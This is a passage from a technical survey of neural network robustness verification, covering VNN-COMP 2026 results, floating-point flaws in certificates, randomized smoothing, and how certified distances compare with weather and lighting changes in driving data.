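VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2025, eight teams took part, and the main track had 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 results list 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 questions. The organisers ran these tools on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one.

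These are the four highest-scoring tools in the main track, along with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that runs a gradient attack, tries linear relaxation and never splits.

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Share of questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
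| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% |

Vibecheck came second although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It received no penalties in the main track.

How much splitting helps depends on the problem. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121. On ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, SuperSimple proved 54 and α,β-CROWN proved 139. When researchers first verified these aircraft networks, some properties took days to check and other checks never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

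The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did on networks of different sizes.

| Networks | Parameters | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

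The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers were about 1,800 times smaller than VGG-16, but their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound than a ReLU. Some of the VGG-16 questions also allowed only a single pixel to change, although others allowed all 150,528 input values to change.

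None of these shares is a certified accuracy. The designers of the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks removed images that simple linear relaxation could verify. For the transformer benchmark, they also removed most images that an attack could break. The remaining images are harder cases than a random sample of test images would be.

Some of the claimed proofs also deserve caution. The competition accepts a claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The tool ACT claimed to prove all 200 transformer properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The claims may be correct, but the benchmark's designers warn that it may fail to expose an unsound verifier because it contains so few counterexamples. Another entrant, SobolBox, samples the network's outputs, searches for the extremes and reports that a property holds if the extremes it found do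 not violate it. Its answers are therefore estimates, like a CLEVER score, rather than proofs. On a benchmark of image generators, it received credit for nine such claims, while no other tool proved more than eight.

### Proofs on paper and networks on real computers

Most verifiers, including Tobler and colleagues' certifier, treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so a proof that is valid for the exact network can fail for the program that classifies the images. Rounding inside the verifier can also make it report a proof that does not hold even for the exact network.

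Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker can exploit both problems. They tested MIPVerify, the program released with *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, on small digit and CIFAR-10 networks. Their attack had three steps:

1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify only just certifies it at the chosen radius.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the perturbed image within that radius that has almost the lowest possible margin.
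3. Change the pixels of this image at random by up to 0.0000002, without leaving the radius, until the network's actual output changes class.

They tried this on 32 images from each dataset, with five ways of computing the network's convolutions. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image inside the certified radius that changed the label. The most vulnerable method was the fastest, which also has the largest rounding errors. With that method, they succeeded on 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images.

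Jia and Rinard looked for images at the very edge of what MIPVerify would certify, where a tiny error is enough to make a certificate wrong, so their attack does not mean that a quarter of its ordinary certificates are wrong. Looser methods gave some accidental protection. CROWN, for example, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones. But when Jia and Rinard could also choose the weights, they built a network that CROWN certified even though its label changed within the certified radius.

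Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 is not enough, because no proof limits the error to such a small amount and a network can contain weights that magnify it.

Szász and colleagues go further by hiding a switch in the network, whose setting depends on the computer used. For example, the sum s = 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 1. In single precision, the format in which many networks run, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so calculating from left to right gives 0. Suppose someone subtracts 4(1 − s) from the margin of the toy network. This term is 0 in exact arithmetic, so the proof of a safe distance of 1 still holds. But in single precision the term is 4, so the margin at (0,0) is −2 and the network answers B without any perturbation.

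A verifier can guard against rounding errors by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. If it does this in single precision and adds in the same order as the network, it bounds s between 0 and 2 and does not certify the altered network. If it works in double precision, or computes 2^24 − 2^24 first, it gets exactly 1 and misses the switch. Szász and colleagues built networks with switches of this kind, and every verifier they tested certified behaviour that the deployed network did not have. Graphics processors make the problem worse because they may add numbers in a different order on each run.

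The available remedies all restrict the network or the computer it runs on. A developer can fix the hardware, the precision and the order of operations, and use a verifier that accounts for rounding in exactly that setting. Jia and Rinard ask the developers of such verifiers to state which implementations their proofs cover. Another option is to restrict weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps, coarse enough that rounding a computed result to the nearest multiple always gives the true result. This removes the error, so the proof applies to the network as it runs. Exact arithmetic in both the verifier and the network would also work, but Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offered it.

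The competition's earlier rules allowed a counterexample to lie slightly outside the permitted region, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the region's limits exactly. If the network's output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still earns its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

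Ordinary programming errors are a separate risk, and two benchmarks test for them. The 3-SAT networks have answers that their designer knew in advance. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks, so it can catch a verifier that wrongly claims a proof even when those attacks fail. On its 60 questions, SuperSimple's gradient attack found no counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45. α,β-CROWN received one penalty on this benchmark and NeuralSAT received eight, but the published totals do not separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples.

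Tobler and colleagues dealt with programming errors by proving their certifier's code correct, which would be a much larger task for a program as complex as α,β-CROWN. A verifier could instead write out each proof in a form that a small, separate program can check, so users need to trust only the checker. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition, which does not yet require it.

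## Certificates obtained by adding random noise

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier out of the network, whereas a verifier tries to bound the outputs of the network as it is. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. A small perturbation barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can barely change how often the network returns each label. This reasoning doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for networks of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues derived the largest certified radius this reasoning allows, after two other groups had proved smaller ones.

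### The theorem and the idea of its proof

Let f(x) be the label that the original network gives to x. The noise ε adds to each input value an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier's label at x is the class that f(x + ε) is most likely to equal. If that class has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the smoothed classifier gives the same label at every point whose L2 distance from x is below

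R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The theorem still holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, most people use a simpler formula that needs only a lower bound p on the top class's probability:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), if p is above one half.

For example, if σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

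The simpler formula gives no positive radius when p is one half or less, but the full formula still may, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out. For example, if the top class has probability 0.45 and the runner-up 0.10, the full formula gives a radius of 0.58σ.

The proof is easiest with two classes, A and B. The noisy copies form a cloud around x, and the network labels a share p of the cloud as A. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. How small could A's share of the shifted cloud be? The worst case puts A's region where the old cloud is densest relative to the new one. The ratio of the two densities depends only on position along the direction of δ, so the worst region is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that region to hold a share p of the old cloud, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. A's share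 of the new cloud is then

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ),

where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. A network with exactly this flat boundary might exist, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

The result also fits the Lipschitz theorem. Cohen and colleagues mention a later finding by other researchers that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance. Dividing the margin, Φ⁻¹(p), by this maximum slope gives the same radius. The slope limit here comes from the noise, so it does not have to be estimated from the network.

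### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it:

1. Run the network on a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and pick the most common label.
2. Run it on a fresh, much larger set, typically 100,000 copies, and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the label's true probability.
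4. If p is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The fresh set matters because a label may have won the first vote partly by luck, and reusing those votes would overstate its share.

The third step uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, which comes directly from the binomial distribution and is valid for any number of samples. With an error probability of 0.001, the bound is the value of p at which a count at least as high as the observed one has probability 0.001. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.989, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is just under 1.15.

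Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. If all n noisy copies receive the same label, the lower bound p on that label's probability satisfies pⁿ = 0.001. For n = 100,000, this gives p = 0.99993 and a radius of about 3.8σ, although the true radius might be infinite. Certifying 4σ takes about 220,000 unanimous copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

The error probability applies to each run of the procedure. Someone who certifies 10,000 images at an error probability of 0.001 should expect up to ten invalid certificates. Dividing the error probability by 10,000 would give 99.9% confidence that all the certificates are valid, and would reduce the largest possible radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

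One can calculate the toy network's vote at (0,0) exactly. The last column gives the radius that 100,000 samples would typically certify.

| σ | Share of votes for A | L2 radius if the share were known | L2 radius from samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.997% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 78.8% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 54.7% | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 44.8% | label is B | label is B |

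For the original network, the true L2 distance from (0,0) to the nearest point with a different label is 1. With little noise, the vote is so one-sided that the number of samples limits the certified radius. As the noise increases, more of the noisy copies land in B's region, until the smoothed classifier gives (0,0) a different label from the original network.

### How the guarantee differs from a CLEVER score

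Smoothing and CLEVER both sample random points around the input. CLEVER uses them to estimate the largest gradient in a ball, while smoothing estimates the proportion of noisy copies that the classifier assigns to a given class. A region of negligible volume can determine the largest gradient, but a region that contains one noisy copy in 70 million can change the proportion by at most one part in 70 million.

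In the earlier example with 3,072 inputs and a hidden steep region, CLEVER almost always returned 5, although the label changes at a distance of 0.69. With σ = 0.5, about 8% of noisy copies land beyond the boundary, and testing 100,000 copies certifies a radius of about 0.68. This calculation does not depend on the number of inputs. Because the boundary is flat, the smoothed classifier assigns the same labels as the original in this example.

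Smoothing also uses only the network's labels, not its gradients, so Goodfellow's staircase, which makes almost every sampled gradient zero, would hardly affect the vote. Both methods can give a wrong answer because of an unlucky sample, but the user of smoothing chooses the probability of that in advance. CLEVER's extreme value fit gives no such probability, because its error depends on how the gradients behave at unsampled points.

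The certificate, however, covers only the smoothed classifier. Suppose the toy network had a tiny region of class B at a distance of 0.01 from (0,0). Almost no noisy copies would land in it, so the smoothed classifier would keep its radius of 0.97 at σ = 0.5, while the original network's safe distance would fall to 0.01. A developer who certifies the smoothed classifier but installs the original network has no certificate for the network in use. A CLEVER score has faults, but it does describe the original network.

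A deployed system can't run the ideal smoothed classifier either, because that would require infinitely many noisy copies of the input. It takes a vote among a finite number of copies and abstains if the result is too close. Cohen and colleagues bound the probability that this vote returns the wrong label, again at a level the user chooses, but they warn that an attacker may be able to force abstentions. A perturbation just inside the certified radius can leave the top class's probability barely above one half, which is often too close for a finite vote to decide. A system that relies on the certificate therefore needs a safe response when the classifier abstains.

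### The cost in computing time, and some shortcuts

Using 100,000 noisy copies per image, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet photograph on one GPU. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at that rate would take over 1,500 GPU hours, a figure *RRISE* (2026) also gives. Predicting a class without certifying a radius is much faster. A vote among 100 noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

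Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this computation, some of which weaken the guarantee. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a second network to predict the radius. On roughly a fifth of test images, the predicted radius exceeded the one from sampling by 27 to 37% on average. These predictions are estimated bounds, like CLEVER scores. *RRISE* also predicts radii, but calibrates them on held-out data so that they are valid with a stated probability.

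Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a test that needs less computation but controls the error rate only on average. On ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 copies per image certified 70% of inputs. The new test approved 56%, using 50 copies to choose the label and one more to test it. It guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will be approved even though a perturbation has changed their label. This guarantee does not apply to any particular image, and the errors could all fall on one class or one kind of scene. It also requires the calibration images to come from the same distribution as the unperturbed images the system will meet.

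*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times as fast as ordinary smoothing. The method calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network near the input. The paper describes the result as statistically sound, but the original theorem avoids this kind of assumption about the network.

Small changes to the vote can also invalidate the radius. Some systems discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure, then take the vote among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example with σ = 1. The network confidently answers 0 below −1 and 1 above 1, and is unsure in between. At the input −0.1, the label 0 wins 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the winning label changes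 at zero, which is 0.1 away. The share of discarded copies changes as the input moves, and the theorem does not allow for that. Counting discarded copies in the total fixes the problem. The two labels then have shares of 18.4% and 13.6%, and the full formula gives exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also tested a confidence filter released by other researchers and found label changes inside radii computed without the discarded copies.

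*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) presents a simple classifier for which floating-point rounding makes the standard procedure produce wrong certificates, and proposes a version of the procedure that stays valid despite rounding.

### The cost in accuracy

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. Networks trained only on clean images also do badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with the same noise added. On ImageNet, accuracy without perturbation was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

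Beyond some point, more noise also shortens the radius. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that the average certified radius stopped growing at a σ between 0.5 and 1, because the noise spread past the edges of each class's region. The toy network in the table above loses its radius in the same way.

Many papers summarise a classifier by its average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a useless classifier can get an arbitrarily high score on this measure. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10 images, and its votes are always unanimous. With 100,000 noisy copies of each image, its average radius is 0.38σ, which grows without limit as σ grows. Certified accuracy at a stated radius avoids this problem,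 because this classifier's certified accuracy never exceeds 10%.

### Denoising with diffusion models

Much of the progress since 2022 has come from removing noise from the noisy copies before the network classifies them. Diffusion models, which people mainly use to generate images, learn to remove normally distributed noise of many strengths. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put an existing diffusion model in front of an existing ImageNet classifier without training either further. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together are also a function from images to labels.

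A diffusion model normally removes noise over many steps, but Carlini and colleagues used only one. The single step gives a blurry but mostly faithful image, while the full process adds sharp details that may belong to a different object. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which uses several steps guided by the original image, likewise found that the randomness of extra steps lowered accuracy on clean images. The problem seems to be the randomness rather than the number of steps, because a method with many steps and no added randomness beat the single step in a test on CIFAR-10.

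Denoising is imperfect, so the classifier sees images unlike those it learned from. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) therefore search for the noise that produces the most misleading denoised images and train the classifier on those images. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet.

| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
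|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% | 29% |

The 2025 figures come from only 100 photographs, so each has a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points, and the gain at radius 0.5 could be due to chance. The gain at radius 3.0 is more convincing. At that radius, the 2022 method reached 13% without retraining the classifier and 22% with ordinary retraining.

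Each figure uses the best σ for its radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole column. In the 2022 experiments, the classifier with σ = 0.25 reached 71.1% at radius 0.5 but 0% at radius 1.0, because even a unanimous vote among 10,000 copies certifies a radius of only 3.2σ, or 0.8. The classifier with σ = 1 reached 13.1% at radius 3.0 but only 50% at radius 0.5. Its accuracy on clean images was 60%, compared with 88.6% for the same network without smoothing. A developer has to choose σ before knowing which perturbations will occur.

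The denoiser also increases the running time. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train one network to classify noisy images directly, using an objective borrowed from diffusion models. They report certified accuracy on ImageNet 5.3% higher on average than that of diffusion-based methods, with about 1/85 of the computation at inference.

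On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 79.3% at radius 0.25 after retraining the classifier on denoised images. Tobler and colleagues' deterministically certified network reached 35.95% at the smaller radius of 0.141. The comparison somewhat favours smoothing because the smoothed classifier was first trained on millions of other photographs.

### Weak guarantees in the L-infinity norm

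All these radii are in L2. A perturbation that changes each of d input values by r has an L2 length of r√d, so an L2 certificate of R guarantees an L-infinity radius of only R/√d. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, √d is 388. A radius of 0.5 allows every value to change by one-third of a brightness level, and even a radius of 3.0 allows slightly less than two.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a broad class of noise distributions that treat every input value independently, the largest certifiable L-infinity radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. Normal noise achieves that rate, so other distributions in the class can't improve on it. Noise drawn uniformly from a ball can do worse.

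The L-infinity radius might shrink less if larger images could tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues argue that they can, because a high-resolution image stays recognisable under noise that would make a small one unrecognisable. If σ could grow in proportion to √d, the radius would not shrink at all. In practice, the ImageNet experiments above used much the same values of σ as the CIFAR-10 experiments.

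For small images, smoothing can do about as well as deterministic proofs, even in L-infinity. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L2 radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to 2.3 brightness levels in every value. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of images at that radius, while deterministic proofs certified 66.04% at two levels for the best network in Kaulen's tests. The deterministic figure has no sampling error and applies to a network that classifies each image in a single pass.

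## What a certified distance covers on driving data

The best smoothed classifiers certify some photographs against a change of almost two brightness levels in every colour value. For the ImageNet networks in the CLEVER experiments, the average scores correspond to less than one level. A road camera records much larger changes every time a cloud covers the sun. How useful a local robustness bound is for driving therefore depends on its size relative to ordinary changes, and on how networks behave when a change exceeds it.

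### How large ordinary changes are

Suppose brighter light raises every value in an image by 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The L-infinity size of this change is 10/255, or 0.039. Its L2 size is 0.039 × √d, where d is the number of values, so it grows with the resolution of the image. The table gives the sizes of four other changes, calculated for very simple images.

| Change | L-infinity | L2 at 32×32 | L2 at 224×224 | L2 at 1920×1080 |
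|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value 10 levels brighter | 0.039 | 2.2 | 15 | 98 |
| White haze at 10% strength over a mid-grey image | 0.05 | 2.8 | 19 | 125 |
| Black sticker over 1% of a mid-grey image | 0.5 | 2.8 | 19 | 125 |
| Sideways shift by one pixel, image half black and half white | 1 | 9.8 | 26 | 57 |
| Sideways blur over three pixels, same image | 0.33 | 4.6 | 12 | 27 |

All of these are far larger than typical CLEVER scores. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32×32, the four networks had average untargeted L2 scores between 0.045 and 0.219. Brightening one of these images by 10 levels moves it an L2 distance 10 to 48 times as large as those scores. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average score with a random target class was 0.299, and the same brightening is about 50 times as large. These scores come from photographs of objects, not roads, so they only indicate the usual scale.

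L2 certificates are also too short. The best smoothed classifier reached a radius of 3.0 on 29% of ImageNet photographs, and that is a fifth of the length of the brightening. L-infinity certificates come closer for changes in brightness. Some CIFAR-10 networks are certified at a radius of eight levels on about a third of test images, which covers any brightening of up to eight levels. But shifting a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel has an L-infinity size of 1. If every value in an image is either 0 or 1, a ball of that radius around it contains every possible image, so only a network that gave all images the same label could be certified at that radius.

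The table also shows why an L2 radius does not carry over from one resolution to another. The same brightening has an L2 norm 45 times as large on a full camera frame as on a 32×32 crop. Many driving networks crop or shrink the frame first, so the relevant size is that of the image the network receives.

A change that exceeds the certified distance need not cause an error. The toy network has a safe distance of 1 at (0, 0), but at (−5, 0) its label is still A and its margin is still 2. The bound describes the worst direction, and an ordinary change may go in a harmless one. The earlier linear classifier has 150,528 inputs, a margin of 10 and weight differences of 0.01. If half of those differences are made negative, changes of less than two levels can still reach the boundary by raising some values and lowering others, but brightening all the values equally leaves the margin at 10.

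### When the correct answer changes inside the ball

A larger certified distance would cover more ordinary changes, but also changes that ought to alter the label. Suppose that turning the 3 on a 30 km/h sign into an 8 means changing ten pixels by half the brightness range. The L2 size of this change is 2.7 at any resolution, because only the altered pixels count. On a 32×32 crop, an L2 ball large enough to include a brightening of 13 levels also includes the altered sign. On a full camera frame, the brightening by 10 levels is 36 times as large in L2 as the change from 30 to 80, so no L2 radius can include the brightening and exclude the altered sign.

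The L-infinity norm has the same problem when contrast is low. Two signs in fog might read 30 and 80, with digits at level 120 on a background at level 136. Raising the digits and lowering the background by 8 levels each turns both signs into the same blank grey image at level 128. A classifier that was correct and certified at a radius of 8 levels on both signs would have to label that image both 30 and 80, which is impossible.

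In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues made small changes to images, within the distance at which real certified networks were provably robust. Human labellers then assigned the changed images to a different class. The networks kept their original answers, as the proofs guaranteed, and so misclassified the changed images. The researchers also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks worse at noticing changes of this kind.

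A larger radius is therefore not always better. Whoever chooses the radius has to judge how much an image can change before a person would read it differently, and that amount may vary from sign to sign.

### Traffic signs under altered conditions

One can also test the changes that matter on the road directly, instead of enlarging the ball. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) did this for two classifiers trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of about 52,000 photographs of 43 kinds of sign. One network was pretrained on ImageNet, took 299×299 images and reached 99.0% accuracy. The other was smaller, learned only from 32×32 sign images and reached 97.4%. Both were trained on images that had been randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured.

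Berghoff and colleagues tested each kind of image change within a stated range, such as rotations of up to 15 degrees, and reported the share of images for which they found no wrong label. Like accuracy against an attack, this share is only an upper bound on true robustness. Both networks scored at least 93.9% for random noise, rotation, and uniform changes in brightness or hue. For L-infinity perturbations, the share was about half for the smaller network and almost zero for the pre-trained one.

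The pre-trained network thus handled brighter light and tilted signs well despite having almost no L-infinity robustness. Any correct certified L-infinity distance for it would have been tiny on nearly every image, and a developer who relied on that distance alone would have expected the network to fail in conditions it handled well. Berghoff and colleagues think part of the difference comes from training, which had included some of the changes they later tested.

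More realistic tests gave worse results. Brightening some parts of an image while darkening others, as sunlight and shadow do, caused many more errors than a uniform change. Robustness to a single sticker on the sign was very low. While 94.7% of images were robust to shifts and 93.0% to rescaling, only 85.5% were robust to both together. If the two kinds of failure had been independent, about 88% would have been robust to both, so some images failed only under the combination.

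Berghoff and colleagues point out that these networks were developed with far fewer resources than a car manufacturer's would be. They chose testing over formal verification because verifiers could not handle networks of this size and mostly supported only pixel perturbations.

### Does small-norm robustness predict robustness to weather?

A small certified distance would still be useful if it predicted which networks cope with fog or blur. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, provide one of the few direct comparisons. They trained six networks to read seven speed limits from 32×32 images and modelled haze as

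x′ = (1 − ε)·x + ε·C,

where C is the colour of the haze and ε is its strength. At ε = 0 the image is unaltered, and at ε = 1 it is a single solid colour. Every value depends on the one unknown ε, so a verifier has to search a line instead of a ball with 3,072 dimensions.

For two small ReLU networks, A and B, Paterson and colleagues used the complete verifier Marabou to find the weakest haze that changed the label, and did the same for L-infinity perturbations. They did this for 30 images of 70 km/h signs and published the results for six:

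| Image | L-infinity, A | L-infinity, B | Haze, A | Haze, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.764 | 0.713 |
| 15 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.760 | 0.810 |

On images 4 and 52, network B is more robust in L-infinity but network A tolerates more haze. On image 114, the L-infinity distances are equal but network A tolerates twice as much haze. Paterson and colleagues conclude that L-infinity robustness is not enough to assess robustness to conditions such as haze. But the search worked in steps of about 0.002, so the L-infinity differences between the two networks are only one or two steps.

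Within each network, the two measures agree to some extent. For network A, the two images with the smallest L-infinity distance tolerate haze of 0.54 on average, the next two 0.71 and the last two 0.76. Network B shows a similar rise. An L-infinity distance might therefore help find a network's weakest images, even if it cannot show which network is better in haze. Six images selected by the researchers are too few to establish this.

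Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) provide further support in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*. They rotated and shifted images at random and counted how often a network still classified each one correctly. The images with the most errors tended to lie near the boundaries between classes, as measured by the values in the network's second-to-last layer. They note that other researchers had found the same for adversarial examples. They also added rain and fog to images from a driving simulator. Of the images whose steering angle had been acceptable beforehand, 45.8% failed in more than a quarter of their altered versions. An average over a test set hides this variation, which is a good reason to measure robustness image by image, whatever the type of change.

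Results for one kind of weather do not predict results for another either. In tests on all six of Paterson and colleagues' networks, the most accurate network was also the best at most levels of haze, but another did better when contrast changed. A third was fairly robust to haze but performed poorly under changes in contrast. These tests sampled individual strengths of each change, and only robustness to haze was formally verified. On the 30 verified images, testing and verification found the same haze thresholds, so the tests had not missed any errors at weaker levels of haze.

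In the same tests, haze seemed to have almost no effect on the classification of 50 km/h signs, even at full strength. The two best networks labelled the solid-colour image left by full-strength haze "50 km/h", so they still gave the expected answer when the sign was no longer visible.

### Proving steering between test conditions

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, published in September 2026, extend the idea of verifying along a line to a network that steers a car. They point out that a ball large enough to contain a night-time image also contains images that no camera could record. Instead, they placed a simulated camera at the same position in clear weather and in a second condition, and verified every blend of the two images:

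x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_condition − x_clear), for s between 0 and 1.

The experiments used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with a car moving at a constant 20 mph on a highway and on an urban arterial road. For each road, one network learned to steer only in clear conditions, and another also learned in fog, at night and in low sun. The networks had about 5,000 to 102,000 ReLU units. Ghalan and colleagues divided the range of s into 16 parts and used CROWN to bound the steering angle in each.

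A steering network has no label to keep stable, so they needed another definition of a safe output. If a steering error Δ lasts for T seconds, a car with speed v and distance L between its axles drifts sideways by approximately

y = v²T²Δ / (2L).

The car had 0.67 m to spare on each side of its lane. With T = 1.85 seconds, the formula gives a steering tolerance of 0.84 degrees. Ghalan and colleagues compared this tolerance with the average change in steering over the whole route. They certified a network if no choice of blends along the route could push that average above the tolerance.

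The table compares the certificates with what happened when the networks drove three laps in each condition.

| Road | Training conditions | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | stayed in lane, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Highway | All four | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified |
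| Arterial | Clear only | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Arterial | All four | stayed in lane, not certified | stayed in lane, not certified | stayed in lane, certified |

The verdicts match in ten of twelve cases. In the other two, the verifier did not certify a network that drove safely. A certificate had to cover fog or darkness that varied from point to point along the road, and some of those patterns did push the average beyond the tolerance. On the driven laps, the fog or darkness had the same strength everywhere. The verdicts match perfectly on the highway, but this is weaker evidence because Ghalan and colleagues had chosen T = 1.85 from the laps on which cars began to leave the lane on that same road. They then used the value unchanged on the arterial, so those results are a fairer test. One of the certified networks there used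 up the entire 0.67 m in low sun.

The paper claims that verification found failures between the test conditions. For the arterial network trained only in clear weather, the average steering change was 0.69 times the tolerance in full-strength fog, but 1.01 times at s = 0.41. With low sun, it was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at s = 0.60. Checking only the two end images would have certified this network in both conditions.

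The car left the lane on laps driven at full strength, where the calculated change was within the tolerance. The peak at intermediate strength led the verifier to the right verdict, but it does not explain why the car failed at full strength. Ghalan and colleagues have not yet driven the network at the intermediate strengths, so they have not confirmed that it fails there.

Averaging over the route can also hide a local failure. The arterial route had 133 measured points, so a steering error of ten times the tolerance at one point moves the average by only 0.08 of the tolerance. If the error lasts 1.6 seconds, the time to the next point, the formula gives a drift of 5 m. Ghalan and colleagues first tried using the worst single image, but this criterion rejected networks that drove cleanly. A limit on the average over each stretch of a few seconds might avoid both problems.

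The proof covers only the blends, which may not resemble the conditions a driver would meet. For example, the simulated car turns on its headlights at night, so a half-strength blend combines weak daylight with half-strength headlights. Replacing the simulator's images with a formula is also difficult. Ghalan and colleagues tried a standard equation for fog that reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulated fog. This result casts some doubt on simpler haze models, including the one that Paterson and colleagues used. Real photographs were unsuitable because a car never passes exactly the same point twice with only the weather changed.

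### Stickers, patches and light

A physical patch is a printed pattern that someone attaches to a sign, a vehicle or the road to mislead a network. Unlike fog, which affects the whole image, a patch changes a small part of it, but can change that part completely. It can use any colour the printer can produce, so its L-infinity size may be close to 1, and its L2 size grows with the area it covers in the image. Both sizes usually exceed any available certified distance.

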